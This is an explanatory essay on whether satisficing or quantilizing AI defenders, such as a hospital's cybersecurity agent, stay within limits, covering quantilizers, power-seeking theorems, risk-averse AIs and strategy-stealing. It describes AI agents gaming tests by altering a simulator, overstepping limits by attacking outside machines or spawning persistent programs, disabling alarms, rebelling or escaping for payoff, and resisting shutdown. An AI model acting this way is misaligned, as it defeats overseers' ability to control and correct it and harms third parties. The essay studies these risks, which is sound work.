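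This agent does not really limit its search, because it has to work out what a maximiser would do in order to find the highest achievable total. It then declines to do it. Like the agent with a simple threshold, it loses no ability to defend, but it also has a rule for choosing among adequate actions. It can prefer actions close to what people normally do, or avoid states from which a malfunction could throw the whole system into disorder. These preferences can conflict with defence, because an agent that can isolate any machine during an attack can also cause chaos.

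The assumptions are harder to accept in security. Dima and colleagues prove that the method works in a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, where the agent sees the current state fully and knows the fixed probability of each result. Including the date in each state prevents repeated states, but intruders hide and adapt to the defence. If attackers raised the frequency of alarms from 50% to 90%, the agent in the example would achieve 92.6%, short of its 95% target, even if it followed its rule perfectly.

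The agent could plan for the worst thing attackers might do, as the defender does in a safety game. But this would narrow the range of results it could guarantee, and that range might not include a 95% chance.

### How much performance a limit costs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that making an agent optimize less strongly would significantly reduce its performance, because the limit applies to all its planning and actions. They did not expect the gain in safety to be worth this loss. They based this on judgement rather than measurement, and the formula for quantilizers suggests that the loss varies. The hospital loses nothing from a limit while *f* is above *q*, but loses a great deal once attackers have pushed *f* well below *q*.

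The objection is also weaker against limits that apply only in some places. Taylor suggested a version of the quantilizer that must keep its impact low only within a chosen area. The hospital could require ordinary behaviour around patient records and drug pumps, and give the agent more freedom with the office computers. DeepMind's survey itself was more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, which need not harm its performance on short tasks. Such an agent could still respond well to an alarm, but it might have no reason to start replacing an old records system this year to prevent attacks next year.

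Carey measured the cost in three simulated tasks, each with a stated score that differed from what the designer really wanted:

- In a driving task, the car should have reached a finish line, but its score rewarded it for moving to the right.
- A one-legged robot should have hopped forward, but its score rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In a pinball game, the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, but this earned points.

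Agents that maximised the stated score did badly in all three tasks. The maximising robot, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from the best fraction of several hundred or several thousand human attempts, did better than the maximisers in every task. But only the hopping robot with *q* at 1% did much better than agents that copied all the human attempts. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying agents. Carey's theory had given a guarantee only for pinball, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help most.

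These results favour mild agents over maximisers when the score is badly wrong, but they give a defender little reason to prefer a quantilizer to an agent that copies its staff well. Small values of *q* also leave few examples to learn from. The pinball data contained 380 human games, so the best 1% is about four games. A hospital forced to lower *q* to 0.1% would need records of thousands of well-handled attacks to find even a few examples.

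### A middle setting

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that a limit can improve results. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed goal dependent only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and tries to reduce outages. Most outages happen because a safety system shuts something down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its changes pass the tests.

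Their remedy is an agent that chooses its mix of policies *P* to maximise

*λ* × (expected score) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

Here *P*₀ is a baseline mix of policies that someone might choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the agent departs from that baseline. The agent stays close to the baseline when *λ* is near zero and is almost a maximiser when *λ* is very large. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if some baseline policies really are better than others, then however little information the designer supplies, there is some stated goal and some value of *λ* with which the agent does better than the baseline. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

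Quantilizers can show the same pattern. Take the hospital's 10,000 plans again, and count a clean year as 1, an intrusion as 0 and the plan that locks doctors out as −50. These values are invented for illustration. The average results are as follows:

| *q* | With 200 plans that stop intruders | With 10 plans that stop intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the staff) | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| 10% | 0.149 | −0.041 |
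| 2% | 0.745 | −0.205 |
| 1% | 0.49 | −0.41 |
| 0.1% | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| 0.01% (maximises) | −50 | −50 |

In the middle column, the best setting is *q* at 2%, and both copying the staff and maximising do much worse. Once stronger attackers have defeated all but ten of the plans, no middle setting is useful. The gains from nine good plans don't offset the loss from one disastrous plan that is as likely as each of them, so the more the agent optimises, the worse it does. If the lockout counted as −5 instead of −50, *q* at 0.1% would still average 0.4. Whether the hospital gains from a mild agent therefore depends on how many ordinary defences still work and how much damage the worst of the high-scoring plans would do.

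This does not contradict Goldilocks' Law, because the law assumes the designer can choose a stated goal that suits the situation, and the hospital has to use its count of intrusions. But the law only establishes that a good setting exists, not how to find one or that the improvement will be large. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

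Their model also lacks an opponent, which affects its central assumption that simple or random behaviour is safe. The assumption is reasonable for an electricity company deciding whether to use a new coding agent, because the grid keeps running if the agent does nothing. But in a hospital under attack, an agent that does nothing lets the intruder carry on.

### Predictable choices

An agent that stops at the first good-enough plan may also be easy to predict. Suppose 100 plans are good enough against ordinary criminals, each with a different weak point, and a more patient attacker has time to prepare for only one plan. If the agent always takes the first plan in the security manual, the attacker can prepare for that plan and get in. If it instead picks at random and keeps its choice secret, the attacker has only a 1% chance of preparing for the right one.

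Quantilizers choose at random, so they get this protection automatically. But an attacker with time to prepare for 30 plans still succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who can scan the network, work out which plan the agent chose and then prepare is only delayed, unless the agent keeps changing plans. A maximiser that expected attackers to study it would also choose at random here, so the advantage is not limited to mild agents.

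*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) analyses a related problem, in which some of the scores an agent sees are false. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 backup copies and the agent restores its records from the copy with the best integrity score. An attacker who controls one copy can give it a perfect score, and the agent will choose it every time. If the agent instead picks at random from 500 copies with good scores, it chooses the attacker's copy 0.2% of the time.

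Everitt and colleagues prove a general limit for an agent that can visit every state, stay in any state it likes and find enough states with high scores. If a share *x* of states have false scores, an agent that picks at random from the states above a suitable threshold loses on average at most

1 − (1 − √*x*)²

of the best possible reward. With *x* at 0.1%, that is about 6%, while a maximiser could lose nearly everything. They add that random choice helps only because the false scores occur exactly where a maximiser would go. If they occurred in random places, it would achieve nothing. Deliberate attack is therefore the situation in which random choice is most useful.

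How much randomising helps also depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupted state. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupted state, whereas one that picks between the two states at random ends up there only half the time. Similarly, if all 100 of the hospital's plans rely on the same scanning software, an attacker who defeats the scanner defeats every plan, and choosing among them at random doesn't help.

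Dima and colleagues suggest that random choice is a safety measure in itself, since an action picked at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point with a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. Both arguments work well when the harmful options are there by accident. But an attacker can add rotten apples, and gains more by doing so the more the hospital relies on a known set of ordinary plans.

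None of this work tested a mild agent against an attacker who adapts to it. Carey's tasks had no opponent, Dima and colleagues' numerical tests measured only how much work planning takes, and the false scores in Everitt and colleagues' model don't change in response to the agent. The matches between AI agents on Hack The Box could be a starting point for a proper test, in which researchers give the defending agents different values of *q*, let the attackers practise against each one, and record both intrusions and lost availability. If the derivation above is right, a defender's success should hold steady while more than a fraction *q* of ordinary defences still work, and then fall in proportion as attackers defeat the rest.

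## Whether a satisficing defender stays within its limits under threat

A hospital can give its agent a fixed standard and a limited search, but the agent might not keep to them. If it can change its own code or write other programs, it could replace itself with an agent without those limits. It could also meet its standard by taking control of machines the hospital doesn't own, or by attacking suspected intruders before they act. Each of these steps may raise the chance of a clean year, so an agent that cares only about getting that chance to 95% has no reason to avoid them.

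### Armstrong's argument

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued, in a short post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that an agent able to improve itself has a very easy way to reach a satisficing goal, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument rests on one inequality:

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

where U is the score. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Replacing a satisficer with an otherwise identical maximiser therefore cannot lower the expected score, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If the hospital's agent needs a complicated plan to reach 95%, rewriting part of its own code may be easier, because the maximiser can then work out the plan. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are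 as dangerous as maximisers unless designers manage to ban every variant of this move.

Readers of the post objected that a satisficer often has nothing to gain by rewriting itself as a maximiser. If its current plan already meets the 95% standard, a higher chance doesn't count as better. If the plan falls short, the agent can make the same decision as a maximiser without rewriting itself.

One reader replied with a case where rewriting does help. Sally, a satisficer, wants an average of at least nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows she will accept the nine because nine is enough, so before the toss her average is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the average to nine.

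The hospital's agent could be in the same position. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers find a new flaw this spring, in which case the best plan gives a 92% chance of a clean year. If they don't find one, the agent can choose between a plan that gives 95% and a plan that gives 98%. If the agent would settle for the 95% plan, its overall chance today is 93.5%. To reach 95% overall, it must choose the 98% plan if attackers don't find a flaw.

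But it can do that without becoming a maximiser, by deciding today which plan it will take. Dima and colleagues' method, in which the agent sets a new target after each event, has this effect. The original target of 95% is the best the agent can achieve, so after a quiet spring its new target is 98%, which is again the best it can achieve. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance still behaves like a maximiser. This is true of Sally because only the best strategy meets her standard. If several strategies met it, she could take any of them.

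A satisficing defender is more likely to exceed its limits when stronger attackers leave it fewer acceptable plans, because it may then have to do everything a maximiser would do.

### What a threshold permits

Even if a satisficer gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, its threshold permits the change, as it permits other extreme plans. The objections do not refute this weaker claim.

Denying the agent access to its own code might not keep it within its limits. Readers of Armstrong's post noted that a satisficer could build a separate maximiser, or a machine that copies itself and is dangerous without being a maximiser. The hospital's agent, for example, could write a program that searches for attackers' computers and shuts them down, and that program might keep running after the agent had finished its task on 31 December.

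The agent could be required to keep the chance of success above 95% at all times, so that it never hands control to something unpredictable. Armstrong tried to design such an agent and found that it would blind itself or switch itself off, because an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its estimate. Once the hospital's agent believed that the chance was 95%, it could protect that belief by disconnecting the intrusion alarms.

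Armstrong later described an agent that tries to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 95% and 97%, it would avoid becoming a maximiser of the hospital's score, because that might raise the chance to 99%. It could still become a maximiser of a different score, which is 1 if the chance falls between the limits and 0 otherwise. The upper limit would also make the agent reject some plans for being too safe, which a hospital would find strange.

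### Counting outcomes

The AI researcher Alexander Turner reached a broader conclusion about satisficers by counting the outcomes an agent can bring about. In this work, an agent has more power when it can reach more of the outcomes that different goals might call for. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple.

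There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to three endings. A maximiser picks the ending worth 10. Turner defines a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability from all the options that meet its threshold, so with a threshold of 5 it picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance that a maximiser survives | Chance that a satisficer survives |
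|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | | **67%** | **67%** |

Averaged over all six goals, both agents survive two thirds of the time, because two of the three endings require survival. Lowering the threshold to 0 would not change this, since the satisficer would then pick each ending a third of the time, whatever its value. Any rule that depends only on the values, and not on which ending has them, gives the same average. Satisficing therefore makes the agent less particular about the ending, but on average no less likely to choose the option that leads to more endings.

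The same reasoning suggests that an agent will often gather power. If it can reach one outcome by staying on the hospital's machines and 99 others only by taking control of machines elsewhere, it will take control of them for 99% of such goals on average. In one of Turner's simple examples, the corresponding ratio is about 10¹⁸² to 1.

Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that if each of *n* distinct changes turns every version of a goal that favours a smaller set of outcomes into one that favours a larger set, then at least *n* times as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The result covers maximisers, satisficers, agents that choose at random, and some agents that learn by trial and error.

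### What the count leaves out

Staying put can be the best choice for most goals even when gathering power offers more options. Suppose that staying put gives one certain outcome, while gathering power offers two gambles between two other outcomes, one with odds of 30 to 70 and the other with odds of 70 to 30. Each goal assigns the values 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes in a different order, so there are six goals. If the certain outcome is worth 9, the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a maximiser stays put. It also stays put if the certain outcome is worth 10, and gambles only if it is worth 0. It therefore stays put for four of the six goals. To rule out such cases, Turner requires the larger set of options to contain copies of the smaller one, with the outcomes swapped. This condition may not hold for a defender, because an attack on somebody else's network can easily fail.

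The count also gives every rearrangement of a goal the same weight. In the hospital example, one rearrangement would reward the agent for publishing all the patients' records. No hospital would choose that goal, so the share of rearrangements that favour power isn't the probability that a real agent will seek power.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main criticisms in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. In his view, a theorem making almost no assumptions about designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Turner could reply that designers may find it hard to choose a safe goal, but Thorstad says this needs a separate argument.

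Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it whatever it has to sacrifice. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He notes that several of the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is far from showing that an agent would disempower humanity. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that, if one assumes little about the designers, agents with many different goals can be expected only to preserve their options and current goals and to leave less of the future to chance.

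These criticisms weaken the claim that AI agents in general will seek power. They are less reassuring about a defender, because "leave less to chance" nearly describes its job. The hospital agent's actual goal, rather than a randomly chosen one, gives it a reason to control other people's machines, since an attacker whose computers it controls cannot break in.

### Striking first

Suppose 20 criminal groups might attack the hospital this year, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of getting in. The chance of a year without a breach is then 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. The agent could raise that chance by improving the hospital's defences or by disabling some of the groups' computers.

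| Plan | Chance of a clean year | Acts outside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 90.5% | No |
| Halve every group's chance with better defences | 95.1% | No |
| Disable ten of the groups | 95.1% | Yes |
| Disable all 20 groups | 100% | Yes |

The last three plans all meet the 95% standard. A maximiser that cared only about intrusions would disable all 20 groups. A satisficer might choose the better defences, but its standard gives it no reason to prefer them to either attack. If it picked one of the three at random, it would attack somebody two-thirds of the time.

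The table also depends on the agent knowing who the attackers are. Criminals often work through computers they have taken over, so the agent might disable a school's server or another hospital's, which would not lower its score.

The goal therefore needs limits on means as well as on results. The hospital could require the agent to act only on machines in the hospital's inventory, use only the passwords it has received, and get a person's approval before starting any program that outlasts the task. Turner's argument does not cover an agent that follows such rules. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" agent that nobody can retarget because it makes the same choice whatever values the outcomes have. An agent that stays on the hospital's machines whatever its score would be stubborn in this one respect. A quantilizer that draws on ordinary security work is similar, because its choice depends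 on which plans are ordinary as well as on how they score.

Writing the rules is hard. Armstrong agreed with a reader that it is very tricky to tell an agent not to become or release a maximiser "or something similar". The hospital can enforce some limits from outside, for example with a firewall that blocks the agent's connections to unknown machines. Those limits don't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. Limits may leave the hospital less protected, however. If better defences could raise the chance of a clean year only to 94%, the agent would have to report that it had missed its standard, even if it could reach 95% by attacking someone.

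A finite task does not by itself limit how much effort an AI agent puts into it. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not built the agents as satisficers, so the incident is not evidence about how a satisficer would behave.

### Agents that gain little from power

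Developers could also discourage an agent from seizing power by making power worth less to it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of money, computing time or other resources less than the last. This is meant as a backup safeguard in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating rather than risk a rebellion.

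In the report's main example, the AI's utility from *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

so $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth no more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It cooperates if 0.51 × *u*(*w*) is greater than 0.50, which requires a payment of about $394. Spread over time, that comes to about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year.

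This AI resembles a satisficer because a few hundred dollars gives it nearly everything it wants. But it still prefers a higher chance of success, however small the difference. By the same formula, an AI certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel if it were more than 99.97% sure of winning. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments would not restrain an extremely powerful AI that was almost certain to succeed. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first and use those systems' work to make later ones safe.

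The design is useful in defence because attackers might try to bribe the hospital's agent. If the agent sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from the hospital and at most a 50% chance of getting anything from a criminal, it refuses the criminal even if he offers the whole universe, because a larger bribe can't make up for a lower chance of payment.

Thornley and MacAskill address the worry that a risk-averse AI might seize power to prevent a disaster. They argue that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Under the formula, the AI's utility is exp(−0.01*w*) below its maximum of 1, so an extra $400 multiplies the gap by exp(−4), or about 0.018, however much the AI already has. If money can make up for the harm, $400 removes about 98% of the gap even after a terrible loss. The AI would then prefer a 51% chance of having the money when disaster strikes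 to a 50% chance of preventing the disaster by taking over.

No one has tested whether a satisficing defender would stay within its limits when it had a real opportunity to seize power. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which language models trained on small gambles remained cautious, though not perfectly, when the stakes were astronomically high. The models were answering questions about gambles rather than defending anything.

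### When the agent expects an enemy

A commenter on the report objected that resources may stop having diminishing value once the AI expects an all-out war. If the winner takes everything, resources are nearly worthless until the AI has almost enough to win, and then each extra unit can be worth more than the one before.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of winning with 40 servers, 10% with 60 and 90% with 80. It has 60 and can take a bet that is equally likely to leave it with 40 or 80. The average number of servers stays at 60, but its average chance of winning rises from 10% to 47.5%. An agent that would refuse a fair bet in peacetime should take this one. Attacking a neighbour's data centre to get more servers could be such a bet.

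Thornley agreed that this follows if the AI believes that only winning the war can reduce the harm. He thought that belief unlikely, and argued that even a fairly small chance of reducing the harm in other ways would restore the AI's caution. This reply fits most attacks on a hospital, where backups and spare equipment limit the damage even if an intruder gets in. It fits less well where one side can permanently disable the other, because the disabled side may have no way left to reduce the harm.

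The commenter also asked what the AI would do if an enemy threatened it. Thornley modelled the AI as trying to minimise the chance that the enemy carries out the threat and nobody can repair the harm. Suppose extortionists threaten to destroy the hospital's records unless its agent lets them in. The agent estimates a 40% chance that they will destroy the records if it refuses and a 20% chance if it obeys. If it refuses and reports the threat, the hospital has a 10% chance of being unable to restore destroyed records. If it obeys, the extortionists can reach some of the backups, which raises that chance to 50%. The chance of permanent loss is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, if the agent refuses and 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, if it obeys, so it refuses.

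If the extortionists threaten to publish the records instead, restoring them does not help. The probabilities are then 40% and 20%, and the agent obeys. Thornley suggests that developers could promise extra payment to an AI that proves somebody is threatening it, which would make up for some losses. Payment might work for an AI that wants money, but it would not make the records secret again, so an agent that cared about the patients' privacy would still have a reason to give in.

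The agent could come to see its operator as the enemy. The commenter pointed out that developers might cut off an AI's payments by mistake or after a change of policy, and that over a long enough time this risk could exceed the risk of a single escape attempt. If the yearly risk were 5%, it would reach 92% over 50 years. Thornley answered that the AI in the example cares very little about anything beyond its next $400. At $10 a day it earns that in 40 days, during which the risk is only about 0.6%, so an escape with a 10% chance of failure would be the riskier choice. An agent whose goal was to keep the hospital safe for 50 years would have to count the risk over all 50 years, which is another reason to give a defender a short period.

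### How states seek security

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a state that wants only to be safe will stop gathering power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their position, and that a state that grows too strong drives others to arm themselves and join forces against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), also assumes that no higher authority protects states, but concludes that the safest course is to become too strong for anyone to threaten, because a state cannot be sure what its rivals intend or how much power it will need in 20 years. He thinks the oceans put domination of the whole world practically out of reach, so great powers try to dominate their own regions. He accepts that other states resist, but thinks they often do so badly because each hopes another will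 take on the burden.

Mearsheimer's argument resembles the cauldron example. Survival is a modest goal, but a state can never be certain that it has done enough to survive, so it keeps seeking more power. A threshold would weaken the argument in the same way. A state that accepted a 95% chance of surviving the next ten years could stop well short of dominance if it judged that it already had that chance. If it wanted to survive indefinitely, it would have to keep lowering its yearly risk of destruction, and dominance would look more attractive.

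Waltz raises the separate question of whether more power makes a state safer at all. In the hospital's case, suppose the agent disables ten of the 20 groups and the other ten retaliate, so that each group's chance of getting in rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The chance of a clean year falls to 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%, which is worse than doing nothing. The strike stops being worthwhile once retaliation roughly doubles the remaining groups' chances. A satisficer that foresaw this would reject the strike, and so would a maximiser. One of Armstrong's readers similarly suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover would arouse opposition. But this gives the agent a reason for restraint only while others can still resist, so it would not restrain an agent that could disable all 20 groups at once.

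The comparison with states fails in two ways that favour the hospital. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so a state that arms itself alarms its neighbours even if it means no harm. A hospital that installs updates and backs up its records threatens nobody. It also has police, courts and software suppliers to turn to, whereas Waltz and Mearsheimer assume that states have no higher authority to call on.

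In another way the comparison is too reassuring. States can usually see a rival's army growing, but people may not notice an agent taking over machines, or know whose agent it is, so the opposition that Waltz expects might come too late. The hospital has to restrain the agent before it takes over machines. Unlike anyone dealing with a state, it can choose the agent's goal, deny it access to other people's machines and switch it off.

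## Whether protecting a whole society is a bounded task

The hospital can give its agent a list of 3,000 machines to protect, but nobody can write such a list for a country. An attacker could shut down the power grid, release a virus or turn citizens against one another, and different people guard against each. A society might still do enough and stop if each kind of defence had a standard it could meet. Defence against an infectious disease has such a standard, which depends on the disease rather than on anyone's choice.

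### The epidemic threshold

Let *R* be the average number of people that each case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others. The epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1, which means that

*p* > 1 − 1/*R*

If *R* is 3, immunity in 67% of people is enough. If *R* is 15, roughly the figure for measles, 93% must be immune.

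A country that only just passes the threshold will still see long outbreaks. If each case infects *r* others and *r* is below 1, one infected traveller leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) cases on average, counting the traveller. With *R* equal to 3, the results are as follows:

| Share immune | People each case infects | Average cases per infected traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | Can grow into an epidemic |
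| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Raising immunity from 70% to 80% prevents 7.5 cases per infected traveller, while raising it further to 90% prevents only about one more, so a health agency could reasonably stop at 80%. If twice as many infected travellers arrived, there would be twice as many small outbreaks but still no epidemic. The hospital's network is harder to protect because a single intrusion counts as failure.

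Some countries cannot reach the threshold by vaccination alone. A vaccine that protects 90% of recipients gives at most 90% immunity, which is too little when *R* is 15. People also don't mix evenly. If 90% of a country is immune but one town has 50% immunity and its residents mostly meet each other, each case there infects 1.5 others when *R* is 3.

Smallpox shows that people can complete such a defence. Estimates of its *R* usually fall between 3.5 and 6, which puts the threshold between 71% and 83%. The World Health Organization's programme did not have to reach that level everywhere, because its workers also traced individual cases and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating the public. Keeping smallpox eradicated takes almost no work, unlike maintaining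 the hospital's backup copies, which someone must keep replacing.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals. Its rash made cases visible, and one vaccine worked against every strain. The defence is complete against natural smallpox, but not against a deliberate release. Most people born since 1980 have no immunity, so the world is now far below the herd immunity threshold. Two laboratories officially still hold the virus, and an attacker who obtained it could start an epidemic. Governments that worry about this still keep stocks of vaccine.

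A pathogen can raise the threshold by changing. Suppose *R* is 3, 80% of people are immune, and a new strain appears that can infect a quarter of the immune people. Only 60% of the population is then protected, so each case infects 1.2 others and an epidemic can start. The country could recover by raising immunity to the old strain to 89%. If the new strain can infect 40% of immune people, even giving everyone the old vaccine leaves only 60% protected, so the country needs a new vaccine. The virus that causes COVID-19 changed in this way by natural selection. Someone engineering a pathogen could make such a change on purpose, after studying which vaccines people had received.

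### Whether defenders need the attacker's abilities

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short online essay, argues that an aligned AI (one that does what people want) needs broadly all the abilities of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) to protect humanity from it indefinitely without itself doing lasting damage. On this view, defence against AI will mostly be unlike smallpox vaccination, which doctors began in 1796, about a century before anyone identified a virus, and which did not require them to know how to make the disease. If that is true, people cannot use a weak AI to defend against a strong one.

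The essay compares security services with terrorists. Both have to search for weak points and know how to shoot, although the security services also need skills that terrorists lack, such as tracking suspects. Similarly, a criminal hacker who changes sides often makes a good security expert. The essay gives three reasons for expecting this pattern:

- Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of the system they are fighting over.
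- Both have to look for weaknesses, especially where one failure would be so damaging that the defender cannot wait for an attack to reveal them.
- Even a lopsided conflict contains evenly matched encounters. An army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but when two groups of soldiers meet, both need to aim well and work together.

The essay also gives a reason against the thesis. An attacker has to show that a weakness exists, while a defender has to show that none does. The defender may be able to rule out a whole category of weaknesses without finding any of them, as with verified software.

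In the comments on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, one reader suggested that attackers and defenders have roughly the same actions available and differ mainly in their goals. The essay's author disagreed, replying that causing a pandemic that kills everyone and preventing one are plainly different problems, so the claim that they require the same skills needs an argument. The author added that proving an operating system correct, as the developers of seL4 did, is an entirely different kind of action from breaking into one. These replies clarify the thesis but also weaken it, because they give good examples of defences that do not resemble attacks. The essay itself describes the thesis as not well argued for and possibly too strong.

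The thesis is most plausible for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Developing a vaccine against a known virus doesn't require the ability to design viruses, but working out in advance what an engineered virus might look like probably does. Even then, the thesis concerns the abilities a defender needs, not how hard it must try, so a satisficing agent could have all of an attacker's abilities and still stop at a fixed standard. The larger problem is safety, because an AI able to cause any catastrophe it is meant to prevent would do enormous harm if it exceeded its limits. A quantilizer that samples its actions from ordinary security work would probably lack many of the required abilities.

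### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether having equally capable AI and far more resources would be enough for defenders. He imagined a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that people can decide how to use later.

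The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. A player does at least as well as an opponent by using a strategy that the opponent could have used, which doesn't require spying. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, had applied this idea to coalitions. Suppose humans form 99 groups, each a match for the AI. The game is then symmetrical, so each of the 100 players can expect about 1% of the influence, and humans together keep 99%.

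Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not learn how to build aligned AI at all. Five others bear directly on defence:

- People need food, clean air and functioning ecosystems. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans could not make an equivalent threat in return.
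- If an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can manipulate that person instead of attacking the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept such a life.
- A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority cannot copy this threat, because it has more to lose.
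- Those who don't mind if the world ends can use productive but dangerous technologies that more cautious people avoid.
- People want many things besides influence over the distant future, so they spend much of what they have on other things. They also have scruples about how they gain power.

Christiano doubted that recklessness would matter much, because he thought it easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. He had no firm opinion on threats but could imagine them being very important. Lukas Finnveden, one of his readers, explained that threats undermine the argument because Taylor's result covers games in which the players divide a fixed total, and a player who can destroy the world can change that total.

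The last failure on the list is the most relevant to satisficing, because a society that stopped adding to its power once it judged itself safe would eventually become unsafe if the AI kept adding to its own. If the AI starts with 1% of all resources and invests everything in future influence, while humans invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of the total investment is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. The difference can also build up over time. Suppose human resources grow by 2% a year because people consume most of what they produce, while the AI reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The AI catches up after about 61 years.

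Taylor's symmetry argument therefore gives a satisficer little reassurance, since it works only if humans compete as hard as their opponent. But Christiano notes that defenders with a large majority could tax those who save the most, and that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without doing the same thing itself. A satisficing society could set a standard for its *relative* position, such as keeping at least ten times the resources of any hostile AI. That standard would stay fixed, but the effort needed to meet it would depend on how fast the hostile AI's resources grew.

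### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, doubted that a safe AI could compete in this way. Christiano's approach to safety relies on AI that serves people's short-term preferences, including their wish to stay in control and correct its mistakes, whereas a misaligned AI can pursue a plan over decades. Wei Dai argued that an aligned AI that defers to its users even when they are wrong will do worse than an AI that plans freely, particularly when hostile systems can exploit the users' errors. People may also not understand the purpose of a subtle long-term plan, and an AI that does only what they understand could then neither use such a plan nor respond to it.

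The hospital's managers might ask their agent each morning to deal with that day's alarms. Meanwhile, an attacker could spend three years building up a company that supplies the hospital's software, without setting off an alarm. The agent would do everything the managers asked and still fail to protect the hospital.

Christiano replied that he had broader short-term preferences in mind than an instruction to start a car company. He meant something like making money while keeping the user in control of it, or gaining influence that the user can direct later. An AI that knew nothing about its user's deeper goals could still look for plans that would help with many different goals. It would not need to observe the hostile AI's strategy, because it could find an equally good one by the same kind of reasoning.

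Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using the narrow meaning to argue that the AI was safe and the broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training, not the final AI, and acknowledged that his terminology had caused some of the confusion. He meant the preferences people would have after careful reflection. Wei Dai saw a new difficulty in this, because an AI might resist being switched off if it thought its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people might want to make sure they could always switch it off.

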